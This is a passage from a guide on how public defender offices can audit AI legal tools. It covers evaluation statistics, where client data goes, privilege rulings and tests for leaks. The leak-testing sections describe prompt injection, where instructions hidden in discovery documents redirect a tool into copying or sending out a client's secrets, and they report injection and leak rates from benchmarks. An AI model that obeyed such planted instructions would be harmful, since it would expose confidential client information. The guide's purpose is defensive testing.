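Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the tool returns. In New Jersey, the defenders marked 66% of the paragraphs they reviewed as relevant, so the early tool had fairly good precision even though its recall was low. Low recall may be fine for someone who needs one good brief to start from. In discovery, recall usually matters more, because a page the tool misses could clear the client.

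Testers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Stammbach and colleagues used F1 to test rerankers (models that judge which results from an initial search are relevant) against a rule that accepts every result.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every result | 67.1% | 100% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1, no extra training | 80.5% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
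| Qwen3 reranker, no extra training | 71.9% | 97.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 reranker, trained on the defenders' markings | 87.0% | 89.9% | 88.4% |

An F1 near 80% is about the same as the score for doing nothing, which is 80.3%. An office should ask for precision and recall separately, and for the score of a trivial rule on the same files. The recall in this table covers only paragraphs that the first search returned. To learn what a search missed, someone has to read the rest of the collection, or a sample if it is too large.

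### How many test items

Suppose a tool answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could easily be a few points higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For small tests, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of items and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

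(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 90 out of 100, this gives about 82.6% to 94.5%.

The more familiar textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several methods on 80,000 simulated sets of test results. With 100 items, the textbook "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a tool gets everything right or everything wrong, because the interval then shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

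Tools often pass every trial in a leak test. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tool that passes all 300 of Alder County's leak attempts could therefore still leak in about 1% of such attempts. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

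| Test items | 95% Wilson interval if 90% are correct | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% | about 15% |
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 6% |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 86.1% to 92.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 0.3% |

The test plan should specify whether the score or the lower end of the interval must reach the pass mark. Alder County's mark for questions about a case file is 85%. If the lower end must reach it, a tool needs 92 correct answers out of 100, or 268 out of 300 (89.3%). The larger test is easier for a good tool to pass, but it costs three times as much to prepare. If only the score must reach 85%, a tool whose true rate is 80% has a fair chance of passing by luck.

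These calculations assume that the items are independent, but questions about the same case usually aren't. If the scans in one file are poor, the tool may get every question about that file wrong. A common adjustment divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per case and *r* is the correlation between results from the same case. With ten questions on each of ten cases and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), 100 questions give about as much information as 27 independent ones. Four questions on each of 25 cases give about as much as 53, so Alder County chooses the 25 cases.

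Ignoring this problem can make results look far more certain than they are. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, found that accounting for grouped trials made the uncertainty intervals for individual models about four times as wide. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual statistical corrections also gave unreliable intervals on small tests, so adding more cases is safer than relying on a correction.

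Asking the same question several times shows how much a tool's answers vary, but it doesn't increase the number of questions tested, so three runs of 100 questions are still only 100 questions. The International Network notes that a model's answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. An office cares about the wider population because its next case won't be in the test.

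Two tools with the same average score can differ in consistency. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logic problems, but answered individual table puzzles more consistently. Guha and colleagues point out that testers who run a system several times must choose whether to count its best, worst or average output. The worst output is the sensible choice when testing for leaks, because one disclosure is enough to harm a client. The average is closer to what a lawyer would experience when searching.

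To compare two tools, the office should give both the same items and look at where their results differ. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends such paired comparisons because they cancel out differences in difficulty between items. Suppose one tool gets 90 of 100 questions right and another gets 84. If only the first is right on ten questions and only the second on four, the six-point gap comes entirely from those 14. Two equally good tools would split 14 such questions at least that unevenly about 18% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that the first tool is better. The office could then reasonably choose between them on cost or confidentiality.

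### Who grades the results

Lawyers who know the type of case should do at least some of the grading, using a written guide and without knowing which tool produced which output. Under the New Jersey guide, graders rated each paragraph's relevance as none, low, moderate or high, and counted the top two levels as useful. The guide also included instructions for treating keyword searches and for flagging any search whose purpose was unclear.

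Even with a grading guide, people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If one lawyer marks 80 of 100 paragraphs as useful and another marks 60, choosing at random at those rates would lead them to agree on 56% of paragraphs (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If they agree on 72%, kappa is (0.72 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.36.

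Stammbach and colleagues got the same value, 0.36, when an independent annotator with law school experience graded 100 of their search results. By convention, this counts as only "fair" agreement. About two-thirds of the disagreements arose because the annotator accepted slightly relevant paragraphs that the researchers rejected. A stricter or more lenient grader could therefore have changed the published scores considerably. The ranking of the models would probably change less, because all of them were scored against the same answer key.

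Alder County has two lawyers grade the same 50 outputs before they divide up the rest. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is low, they discuss the disagreements, rewrite the grading guide and try again on new outputs. They will probably agree more often on whether an officer opened the trunk before the driver consented than on whether a paragraph is "useful", which is partly a matter of taste.

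The Council on Criminal Justice would probably also want an outsider involved. Its framework classifies a system that processes sensitive personal data as a substantial risk and calls for validation by experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency. Few county offices could afford that, and the Council lists smaller agencies' access to independent expertise as an open question. A neighboring defender office might grade a sample in exchange for the same help later, using only files that the office running the audit is free to share.

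### Checking a judge model

A judge model can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but someone has to check its grades against human ones, whether the outputs are legal answers or descriptions of police footage. If the test files come from real cases, sending them to an outside judge model could also cause the disclosure that the audit is meant to prevent.

High overall agreement with human graders isn't enough. Arawjo simulated studies that use judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". With yes-or-no grades and Cohen's kappa, some risk remained. Judges systematically prefer certain kinds of answers, such as longer or more confident ones, which can favor one tool over another.

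An invented example shows how this can happen. Two tools each get 70% of answers right, but one writes short answers and the other writes long ones. The judge accepts 95% of right answers from both. It also wrongly accepts 10% of the short-answer tool's wrong answers and 40% of the long-answer tool's, so it scores them at 69.5% and 78.5%, a nine-point gap between equally good tools. Across both tools, the judge agrees with the human graders 89% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.73, which researchers usually call "substantial" agreement.

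To find such a bias, the office takes a random sample of outputs from each tool and has lawyers grade them without seeing the judge's verdict or the tool's name. It must not reuse outputs that helped it write the judge's instructions. For each tool separately, it then works out the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct the judge's score:

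corrected score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the long-winded tool, that is (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 70%. The same calculation for the short tool, using its specificity of 0.90, also gives 70%, which removes the false gap between them.

The correction is only as good as the human sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores can become unstable when the sample is small, and that using one sample for several models adds another risk. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human grades, but 15 is a bare minimum. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 50 answers would contain only about five wrong ones, and the estimate of specificity would depend on those alone.

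Alder County can avoid most of this difficulty because its test is small. Two tools answering 100 questions each produce 200 answers. At five minutes per answer (another invented figure), lawyers could grade them all in about 17 hours. If the office runs every question three times, the total rises to 600 answers and 50 hours, and a judge model becomes more attractive. The lawyers could then grade the first run and have a judge model on the office's own server grade the other two. The lawyers' 100 grades per tool from the first run could be used to check the model's grading.

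## Checking where client files go and who can obtain them

To find out where a vendor stores a client's file, how long copies last and who could demand one, an office has to trace the file through every company that handles it, read the contracts and test the settings. The office can learn a lot about a tool by asking it questions, but the answers won't establish these facts.

### The path of one recording

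Suppose a lawyer uploads a jail call to a commercial product. The vendor typically stores the recording on servers it rents from a cloud host. The vendor's software transcribes the call, splits the text into passages and adds them to a search index. When the lawyer asks a question, the software sends the relevant passages to a language model, which may run on a third company's computers. The vendor then saves the answer in the chat history.

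By this point, the client's words may be in the recording, the transcript, the index, the chat history, the model supplier's logs and several sets of backups. Deleting the recording may leave the other copies. The vendor's support staff may be able to open files to fix a problem, and the model supplier's staff may read conversations that a safety filter has flagged.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed the major model suppliers' terms as of September 2025. Anthropic had just decided to train on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, and to keep them for five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI trained on conversations from free and Plus accounts by default. Both companies gave enterprise customers' data more protection.

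The terms also had exceptions. If an OpenAI user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, the company could train on the whole conversation even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic kept conversations with such feedback for up to ten years, and prompts flagged by its safety filters for up to two years. Those filters look for violence, among other things, and defenders' files often describe it. Suppliers change their terms often, so an office needs the current terms for the type of account its vendor uses.

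A court can override any of these terms. In May 2025, in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer ChatGPT conversations, even ones users had deleted. The order also covered customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so it could have applied to a legal product built on those models. Enterprise customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt. The order was still in force when Mireshghallah and Li wrote. An office should ask whether its vendor has a zero-retention agreement with the model supplier and whether any preservation order applies.

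### The lawyer's duty and Opinion 512

Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized disclosure of client information. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the association explained how the rule applies to generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules.

According to The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the opinion requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into a "self-learning" tool, one that may later reveal what users entered. A lawyer who uses such a tool for general ideas, without entering client information, does not need consent. The National Law Review describes the requirement more broadly, as covering any generative AI used to provide legal services. The passages The Bar Examiner quotes fit the narrower reading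 better.

The lawyer must also review the tool's privacy policy, terms of use and contract before entering client data. If the client's consent is necessary, a standard paragraph in an engagement letter is not enough.

### Can prosecutors obtain AI conversations?

The duty of confidentiality stops lawyers from volunteering information, and two other rules limit what a court can force them to reveal. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Judges disagree about whether people lose these protections when they type protected material into an AI tool.

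Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to write reports on his possible defenses. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither privilege nor work-product protection applied to them.

Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on his conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Heppner had also acted on his own. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned as their agent. The documents were not work product because no lawyer had asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. *AI and Privilege After United States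 v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the ruling flawed and argues that under it, a defendant would lose privilege merely by using an AI translator.

Other courts, however, have protected AI-assisted material as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan federal court refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over such material. According to Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*, the court said that requiring disclosure would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment." Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed in a Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* A party usually loses this protection only by giving material to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to get, and using an AI tool does not automatically do either. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In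 on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a similar ruling from a state court.

All three cases are civil, and their reasoning is less reassuring for criminal defendants. Dominguez Braswell thought an opponent was unlikely to obtain the material "absent some legal process to compel it". A public defender's opponent is the government, which can use search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. Cheong and colleagues warn that data held by AI or cloud providers may fall outside both protections, which would expose it to such warrants and subpoenas.

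None of these rulings decides whether a defender's own use of a contracted product is protected. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists lawyers' own use and non-public tools among the questions that *Heppner* left open. A defender whose contract forbids the vendor to train on client files or disclose them should be in a much stronger position than Heppner was, though no court has confirmed this. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning also applies to some enterprise services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions, and recommends that lawyers supervise any such use.

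Clients can also give up privilege without their lawyer's knowledge. One defender told Cheong and colleagues that clients now arrive with material from ChatGPT. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he gave up the privilege. Auditing the office's own tools won't prevent this, so lawyers need to warn clients at the first meeting.

### Court orders that restrict AI

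A protective order limits what the parties may do with evidence they exchange. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) describes four types of AI clause that federal courts have used. The federal court for northern West Virginia takes a fifth approach in a standing order, *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Review Criminal Discovery* (2026), which applies to every criminal case there.

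The table applies the wording of each order to Alder County's two candidate tools. Courts have not ruled on these exact situations.

| Order | Commercial product | Open model on the office's server |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (civil): no confidential data in any generative AI platform | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Western Washington (two criminal cases): no AI tool if an outside party keeps rights to the data without agreeing to the order | Allowed only if every company with such rights agrees | Probably allowed, because no outside company gets the data |
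| Colorado (civil): the provider's contract must bar training, limit disclosure and allow deletion | Allowed with the right contract | Probably allowed, though the wording assumes an outside provider |
| Kansas (civil): notice to the other side and a secure system; no discovery in public AI tools | Allowed if it meets the conditions | Allowed if it meets the conditions |
| Northern West Virginia (all criminal cases): no sensitive discovery in any AI tool without the government's written consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |

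The Washington wording favors a local model, because Bush expects most commercial providers to refuse to be bound by an order in a particular case. The West Virginia order covers AI tools "whether cloud-based or otherwise", so a local model has no such advantage there. The order's list of sensitive material includes home addresses, phone numbers and images of people unconnected to the crime, so it would cover many police reports and much body-camera footage. It exempts public records, material the defense finds for itself and discovery solely about the defendant. Redacting the sensitive details also lifts the restriction.

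To get consent, the defense lawyer must name the tool and certify that it does not use the material for training or expose it to unauthorized third parties. The lawyer must also promise to delete the material when the case ends. The defense therefore has to tell its opponent which tools it wants to use, and the opponent can refuse.

Courts have real reasons to restrict public tools. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* explains that the Kansas court found it impractical to retrieve data once a model has absorbed it. The court also feared that parties would hand over less evidence, or redact more of it, if the other side could upload everything to a public chatbot. These reasons apply much less to a model running on a defender's own server.

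Disputes over AI clauses can also delay a case. In *United States v. Thomas*, a New York prosecution, the two sides negotiated over one for more than a month while the government withheld discovery. The lawyer Michael Berman reports that the defense asked the court to order the release of at least the non-sensitive files. In August 2026 the judge refused and told the parties to keep negotiating.

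A lawyer can break such an order without uploading anything in the usual sense. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his hard drive and gave Codex, an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to the folder. On December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that this counted as submitting the files to an AI tool, and that Tillman should first have certified in writing that the tool met the order's safeguards. The ruling came in a civil case and the parties can still object to it, but a defender should assume that connecting an agent to a case folder shares everything in it.

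### Five checks, and what a certificate leaves out

Vendors often answer questions about confidentiality with a security certificate or an auditor's report. These documents show that someone assessed particular controls on particular systems, which may not include the ones that matter to the office. For example, the legal software company Filevine says on its security page that it completed a questionnaire called SAQ-A for its use of the payment service Stripe. The questionnaire concerns card payments, so it doesn't show whether case files are secure.

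*How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) describes a serious security hole that a researcher found in a Filevine system in October 2025. The code of a web page for one law firm's installation contained the address of a service that required no login. A simple request to that service returned an administrator's key to the firm's entire file store, where a search for "confidential" brought up nearly 100,000 results. The researcher stopped there and reported the problem, and Filevine confirmed on November 21 that it had fixed it. After talking with Filevine, the researcher concluded that the hole affected only one firm and a non-production system, one outside the company's main service. But that system gave access to real files, so an office's checks have to cover test systems too.

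| Check | Evidence that counts | What a certificate does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the data path | A vendor diagram naming every company, copy and storage period | Whether the office's files stay within the systems assessed |
| 2. Read the contracts | Signed terms, including the vendor's terms with its model supplier | What each company may do with the files |
| 3. Test deletion and export | A complete export, then searches that find no trace of deleted test files, plus written confirmation about backups | Whether deletion reaches transcripts, indexes and the supplier's logs |
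| 4. Inspect traffic and access logs | Records of outside connections and of everyone who opened a test file | What the product does under the office's own settings |
| 5. Confirm separation between cases | Failed attempts to reach one case from an account limited to another | Whether the office's permissions are correct |

The office should draw a diagram of where client files go. It should ask the vendor for a list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle data for it, and find out what each one receives. The diagram should include backups, test systems and any connected agents. In the invented example of Alder County, a file in the commercial product passes through three outside companies: the vendor, its cloud host and its model supplier.

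A defender's office should read the vendor's contracts, and the clause that Dominguez Braswell wrote for the Colorado case is a good minimum standard. Under that clause, the contract must bar the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The provider may pass data to other companies only when the service depends on it, and those companies must accept equally strict terms. The customer must be able to have the data deleted and must keep written proof of all these protections. The office should also ask for notice of any subpoena or warrant, where the law allows it, so that it can object before the vendor hands over any data. The contract should also cover feedback buttons, human review of flagged text and changes of model supplier.

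The judge rejected the plaintiff's weaker proposal. It required a "secure, closed-circuit environment", which the judge thought dealt mainly with break-ins. It also barred platforms whose terms let the provider train on the data or have people review it internally, but the judge found this too limited and vague. The proposal included no right to have the data deleted. An office should therefore require specific terms on training, disclosure and deletion, rather than accept a vendor's promise of a "closed" system.

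*Test deletion and export.* Alder County uploads 20 invented files, each containing a marker, a unique made-up phrase that appears nowhere else. Staff ask questions about the files, export everything and check that the export is complete. They then delete the files and search again after the 30 days that the contract allows for deletion. The originals have gone, but the search function still returns passages from three of them. The vendor has apparently failed to clear its index, so the office keeps its closed cases off the product until a repeat test finds nothing. (All these figures are invented.)

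Even if the office can no longer find the files after deletion, copies may remain in the vendor's retention and backup systems. Tillman admitted that he "cannot independently certify" what happened in his provider's systems, and a defender's office couldn't either. It has to rely on the vendor's deletion records and written confirmation.

The office can run monitoring software on a test computer to list the outside addresses the product contacts. This may reveal an analytics company that the vendor didn't disclose, but it won't show where the vendor's own servers send data next. To test the access log, the office can ask the vendor's support staff to open a made-up client file, then check whether the log records who opened it and when. If the log doesn't record this access, the office can't use it to rule out access by others.

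To check that the tool keeps cases separate, the office creates two invented cases and gives a test user access to only one. That user then tries to reach the other through search, exports, old links and direct web addresses. Staff should also try any sharing links without logging in, since Mireshghallah and Li report that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok. Staff need separate tests with many prompts to check whether the tool's answers reveal information from the other case.

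These tests would probably have missed the Filevine security flaw, which the researcher found by reading the site's code. An office should also ask the vendor for the report from its latest penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, and for proof that it fixed the problems they found. Staff should not probe the vendor's systems beyond their own accounts without written permission.

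### What changes when the model runs locally

*The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, an essay on MIT's website, proposes AI systems that run inside defender offices so that data never leaves their control. It cites *Heppner* as support but overstates the ruling, describing it as a rejection of privilege for AI documents "even when used in legal workflows". In that case, the defendant had used a public chatbot without his lawyers' direction.

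A better legal argument for local processing is that if no outside company has the files, the government cannot get them from one without the office's knowledge. It has to come to the office, where a lawyer can assert privilege. A local model also removes the risks of a vendor training on the files, changing its terms or having its systems breached.

The office then has to provide the security it would otherwise have bought. Someone can still steal a laptop, infect the server with ransomware or give a user access to the wrong case. In some counties, the technology department that runs the defender's server may also work for the sheriff or the prosecutor, so the office needs to know who holds administrator passwords. Running an open model on a rented cloud server sends data through an outside host again, and a web search feature can send case details to a search company.

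Alder County runs the same deletion test on its own server. No outside company receives the files, and the tool's search finds none of the 20 after deletion. But all 20 remain in the county's nightly backups, which it keeps for 90 days (these figures are also invented). The office also disconnects the server from the internet to confirm that transcription and search still work. When staff reconnect it, they find the transcription software trying to send usage statistics to its developer, so they block the connection before loading any client files.

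## Measuring whether a tool leaks client information

A tool can reveal a client's secret in its answers even when it stores every file in the right place. To measure how often this happens, a tester plants information in invented files and tries to make it appear where it shouldn't. The leak rate is the share of attempts that reveal protected information. Tools can leak in four ways, and each needs its own test.

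| Leak | What the tester plants | Who asks | What counts as a leak | What the rate divides by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces training data | Random codes in the training text | Anyone who can query the trained model | The model writes out a planted code | Planted codes |
| Search crosses between cases | Unique facts in one client's file | A user working on another client's case | Any of those facts in the results or answer | Cross-case questions |
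| A document redirects the tool | An instruction in one document and a secret in another | The client's own lawyer, making a routine request | The secret appears where the instruction directed it | Attempts in which the tool read the document |
| The tool tells the wrong person | True facts that the recipient should not learn | The client's own lawyer, asking for a letter | Any of those facts in the letter | Letters the tool wrote, with refusals reported separately |

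### Markers and the leaks they miss

The easiest thing to plant in a client's file is a marker, such as a unique made-up phrase, and finding it anywhere else proves a leak. But markers detect only word-for-word copying, so they miss most leaks, which are paraphrases.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared ways of detecting leaks. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in which AI agents handle sensitive records containing exact markers, realistic fake identifiers and ordinary facts. On a separate set of 1,000 text segments, a search for exact markers found only 8% of the leaks. Adding a search for recognizable formats, such as Social Security numbers, raised this to 18%, and adding a judge model that looked for paraphrases raised it to 93%. A typical paraphrase mentioned that a patient was being treated for diabetes without giving the diagnosis code.

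Blocking copied text doesn't prevent leaks either. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a filter that stopped a model from repeating long passages of its source documents. Copying fell to zero, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous answer still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts in three questions.

Alder County therefore plants a marker, a fake phone number and a plain fact in each test file. The fact might be that the client spent the night of the robbery at his sister's house. The county's lawyers list other ways of stating each fact so that software can search for them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) uses this method, with a judge model to catch paraphrases missing from the list.

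The office must also check that each test can detect a leak. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attack recovered almost nothing from a search index of clinical notes, even when the index was unprotected. A low score with protection on would therefore have been little evidence that the protection worked. Before testing whether the tool keeps two cases separate, Alder County gives the test user access to both and confirms that the planted facts appear.

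### Strings memorized in training

If a vendor trains a model on client files, the model may later repeat them to other customers. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed how this can happen with a small language model. They added one sentence containing a Social Security number to a collection of financial news, then trained the model on the collection. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest of the number.

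To measure weaker memorization, they plant a random string and compare it with all the strings they could have planted instead:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

The rank is the planted string's position when all possible strings are sorted by the probability the model gives them, from highest to lowest. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks thousandth has an exposure of about 20. Without memorization, a typical number would rank near the middle, with an exposure of 1.

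Carlini and colleagues applied the measure to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A phrase planted 10,000 times in the training data reached an exposure of only 10, which put it in roughly the top thousandth of possible phrases. Phrases that appeared about once in a billion showed no sign of memorization.

The buyer of a finished product cannot run this test, which requires planting strings in the training data and seeing the probabilities the model assigns. A buyer usually sees only text. Asking the model for the secret is a poor substitute. In the nine-digit experiment, the planted number ranked first overall, but it began with 2 and the model's most probable first digit was 0, so a simple request would have missed it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same measure on newer language models because probabilities can reveal slight memorization that does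 not appear in generated text.

For a commercial product, the office has to rely mainly on a contract that forbids the vendor from training on the office's data. It can also plant markers and ask about them from an unrelated account after each model update. If the tool reproduces a marker, something has gone wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that the vendor has followed the contract.

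Using an open model does not change its weights, so the office's files become training data only if the office trains the model further. In that case, the office has the access it needs to calculate exposure.

### One client's facts in another client's case

Search software ranks passages by how well they match a question, regardless of who may read them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) built a shared system containing 100 invented documents from each of three departments. They asked 300 questions in which a user from one department sought another's documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the checks were in place.

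The leak count included any forbidden passage that the search returned, even if the final answer left it out, because a model may reveal anything in the text it receives. An office that sees only the answers would probably measure a lower leak rate on the same system.

The result is good evidence that permission checks work when every document has the right owner's label. Real offices misfile documents, and some of their cases are very similar. Two clients may face charges for the same robbery, or a former client may be a witness against a current one. Alder County writes pairs of invented cases like these and deliberately mislabels a few documents. It also asks questions about one case from an account that can open both, since many of its lawyers have that access.

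When a tool checks permissions also matters. Some systems search everything first and then remove forbidden passages, so other clients' documents can crowd out the right ones. In Arceo and Narsing's test of such a system, nothing leaked, but the share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Applying the permissions during the search avoids this loss of relevant results.

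Testers should also ask questions in the languages their clients speak. Liu and colleagues report that a filter blocked English attempts to extract personal data but allowed leaks for 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili ones.

### Documents that carry instructions

A language model receives the lawyer's request and the documents together, and it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. Public defenders are especially exposed because discovery comes from their opponent and often contains emails, web pages and phone data written by strangers.

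To test for it, the office invents a document containing a harmless instruction to do something the lawyer didn't request, such as copying a marker from another document into the tool's answer. A lawyer then asks for an ordinary summary of the file. If the tool can send messages or open web pages, the tester also checks whether the marker left the system that way. The office doesn't count attempts in which the tool never read the invented document, because they don't show whether it would follow the instruction.

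Each test document containing a hostile instruction needs a clean copy for comparison. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that attacks through documents and other outside sources succeeded 78.9% of the time, counting any leak of protected information as a success. But final answers leaked in 26.6% of scenarios with no attack and in 27% to 28% of those with one, so many of the attacks counted as successes probably coincided with leaks that would have happened anyway. The difference in leak rate between the two versions is a better measure of the instruction's effect than the success rate.

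Permission checks help with only part of this problem. They stopped all 90 injection attempts in Arceo and Narsing's tests, but in those tests a user wrote the hostile text to try to reach another department's files. A document in a client's file can contain instructions that target the rest of that file, which the lawyer is allowed to read. The office can limit the damage by choosing a tool that cannot send anything out or browse the web while it reads discovery.

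### True facts sent to the wrong person

Suppose a lawyer asks the tool to draft a letter asking the prosecutor for a plea offer. The tool has the whole file, including the client's account of what happened, a psychiatric diagnosis and the lowest offer the client would accept. The letter could reveal these facts to the prosecutor, and checking the lawyer's permissions would not prevent this because the lawyer is allowed to see the whole file. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) discusses the same danger in assistants that draft email replies, and calls for strict access rules in systems that several people share.

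Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains what is wrong with such a letter. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about and why it is shared. The diagnosis belongs in an application to a treatment program. In a letter to the prosecutor, it could harm the client or be the whole basis for requesting treatment instead of jail. A general list of sensitive topics cannot determine what a particular letter should disclose, so Alder County's lawyers list the facts that each test letter must include and those it must leave out.

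Several benchmarks apply the theory to language models. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the earlier ones. ConfAIde found that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens extended the testing to agents carrying out tasks, and AgentDAM tests whether web agents use only the personal data a task requires. Most of the earlier benchmarks involved only one or two facts at a time, far fewer than a client's file contains.

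CIMemories gives a model about 147 facts about each of ten invented people, then has it write messages to recipients such as a landlord or a bank. A fact counts as leaked if it ever appears in a message where it doesn't belong. Over five runs of every task, GPT-4o leaked 14.8% of the facts, GPT-5 leaked 25.1% and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after running 40 tasks once each. So a few letters without leaks are weak evidence that a tool is safe. If each draft has a 1% chance of leaking, a lawyer who requests 50 has about a 40% chance of at least one leak.

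Leak rates vary widely among 2026 models. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 office and household tasks, each with lists of what to share and what to withhold. Twelve agents leaked in more than half of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included all the required information in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included all of it in 96.6%. Newer models have since replaced both. Because they selected tasks that had made other models leak, Goel and Gurevych's rates are better for comparing agents than for predicting leaks in ordinary work.

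Clear instructions can greatly reduce leaks. *Trilemma* (2026) ran seven open models in simulations where some agents held personal information. The share of those agents that disclosed it fell from 71% with no confidentiality instruction to 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one. An office should therefore test a product with the vendor's actual instructions and ask the vendor whether the office can strengthen them. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) has the agent consider, before acting, who will receive information and what they could infer from it. This cut privacy failures by 53% to 80% but also made the agents less useful, by an amount that varied by model.

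Even a model that withholds a fact can hint at it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model given the secret word "violin" avoided the word but described a slender stringed instrument of warm amber wood. When told to avoid anything related to the secret, most models avoided the subject so consistently that the avoidance became a clue. These leaks appeared in stories and long jokes but hardly at all in short jokes, so a brief, factual letter to a prosecutor may be safer than a long narrative about the client's life.

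Newer benchmarks are moving toward longer interactions. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends CIMemories to conversations between agents, and *AgentCIScope* (2026) and *AgentPrivArena* (2026) also test how agents handle private information. But most research still concerns other risks. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with protecting conversations from direct exposure. The remaining 8% covered leaks through agents and two other problems.

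### No benchmark for privilege

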